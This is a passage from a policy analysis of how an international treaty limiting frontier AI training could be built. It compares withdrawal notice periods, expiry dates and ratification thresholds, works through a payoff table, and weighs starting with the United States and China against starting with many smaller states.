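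They argue that an explicit threat of force strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit how force is used. A member could use force only as a last resort, would have to announce what would end the operation, and could not annex territory or try to change the regime. These limits are useful, but the council would judge whether a member had respected them. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

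Penalties would also have drawbacks for the leader, since American companies would lose chip sales and someone would have to monitor the states that stay out. For states far behind, the Montreal Protocol's combination of trade restrictions and payments seems a better model than threats alone.

### Leaving and expiry

A close follower may tolerate unequal terms for a few years but not permanently. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the training limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

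Four months' notice is fairly short. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared in 2010, so roughly seven in ten set a longer one. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their proposed treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Members could use force against the state after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. Leaving would mean giving up most advanced AI, so it would do little to help a state catch up.

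The two proposals differ because they assume different things about outsiders. Finke assumes that a state outside the agreement might catch up in about four months. Members that had to give 12 months' notice to withdraw would then have to wait another eight months before they could respond. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to keep chips away from such a state or, if necessary, destroy its chips. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

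An easy exit matters most to China, because states further behind gain little by escaping a cap they can't reach. But the United States could use the same exit. Finke notes that it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice invoked the withdrawal clause of the Paris climate agreement. China would have to consider what would stop a future president from leaving once American developers found a way to pull far ahead. Both countries would in theory have to surrender chips, but this would be harder to enforce against the stronger one.

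A fixed end date gives the follower more certainty, though Finke expects developers to spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. The date may also favour one side. If China expected to make competitive chips by 2031, an agreement expiring in 2032 would suit it much better than one expiring in 2029, and the United States would probably prefer the earlier date.

### Waiting until enough states have joined

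Some treaties take effect only after a certain number of states, or states responsible for a certain share of the problem, have joined. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. An AI treaty could use shares of the world's frontier computing power instead of emissions.

Suppose the leader has 60% of that capacity, a close follower has 30% and a third state has 10%. Each tenth of the capacity that comes under a training limit is worth 1 point of safety to every state, whether or not it is a member. Obeying the limit costs the leader 7 points, the follower 4 and the third state 2. If the third state stays out, the follower gets:

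| Follower's choice | Leader signs | Leader doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, no threshold | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Stays out, no threshold | 6 | 0 |
| Signs, 90% threshold | 5 | 0 |
| Stays out, 90% threshold | 0 | 0 |

Without a threshold, the follower does better by staying out, whether or not the leader signs. With one, the follower's signature doesn't bind it until the leader also signs, so it risks nothing by signing and may gain 5 points. It can no longer benefit from the leader's restraint without signing, because the leader isn't bound unless both sign. The threshold changes the leader's choice in the same way, since the leader gets 2 points if both sign and nothing if either refuses.

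The same clause gives the follower a veto, which it could use to demand a payment of nearly 2 points, the leader's entire gain.

The third state would still stay out, because it gets 9 points outside and 8 inside. A threshold of 100% would make joining its better choice but also give it a veto. If it refused for an unrelated reason, such as an election at home, the other two would get nothing. The leader would receive 3 points with all three states in, compared with a fairly safe 2 under the lower threshold, so it should insist on full membership only if the third state is more than two-thirds likely to sign. The follower would get 6 points instead of 5, so it should insist only if that likelihood is above five-sixths.

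The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change nearly stalled in the same way. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could reach its ratification threshold only if Russia joined. Russia ratified it in 2004, several months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

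A threshold for entry may not keep members in after they join. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies research on environmental treaties to space debris, includes two conditions for a stable agreement. Each member must do better inside than outside, and the members' total gain must exceed the sum of what each could get by leaving on its own.

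In the example, the leader and follower together gain 7 points from the agreement. The leader could get 3 by leaving if the follower kept to the limit, and the follower could get 6 in the reverse case. These add up to 9, so no side payment between them could make both prefer to stay. The agreement would be stable if it lapsed whenever coverage fell below 90%, because neither could then leave and still benefit from the other's restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar rule, under which one member's notice ended the treaty for all.

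Thresholds deal with free riding and the fear of being the only state to hold back. They don't make lopsided terms fairer, so a lagging state worried about relative gains would still refuse. They would also require counting the world's frontier chips, which governments might not be able to do until the treaty's inspections had begun.

### A few leading states or many followers first

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that no training cap can work without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. The two governments could use that time to recruit other states.

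Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical way this might happen. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later, and other countries could join the reporting system using the same forms.

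MIRI adds that monitoring is most expensive at the beginning, when a few members have to watch many outsiders. Small countries are the least able to pay for it, and many lack the necessary intelligence services. If the great powers paid for the early monitoring, joining later would be cheaper. But the rules would already be written by then, much as they were for the non-nuclear states when the superpowers presented them with the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

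A large group of lagging states could start without waiting for the United States or China. Norway and Finland gathered the first signatures for their Call for Control within days. Such a group could train testers together, agree on common tests, and let its public agencies buy only models that pass. Developers that wanted those customers would have a reason to cooperate even if their own governments didn't.

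Some followers also make chips or chipmaking equipment that both AI powers need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of the memory used in AI chips. These countries could in theory supply only countries that accepted safety rules, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so their threat to cut off the United States would be hard to believe.

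Starting with a broad membership might also make the rules more acceptable. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count in which 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent AI governance initiatives, while only the G7 countries belonged to all of them. They suggest treating a say in the rules as a benefit in itself. Having a say could matter more than subsidised software to a country such as India, which has refused treaties it considered discriminatory.

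For a training cap, the argument for a small group is stronger, provided it soon brings in the countries that supply the chips. A hundred followers could sign a cap without slowing any frontier training run. For common tests and incident reports, the argument for a larger group is stronger, because its members can begin the work themselves and each new member adds languages, testers or customers. The followers could work on testing now and also agree on what they would want from a training cap, so that they have demands ready if the United States and China ever produce a draft.
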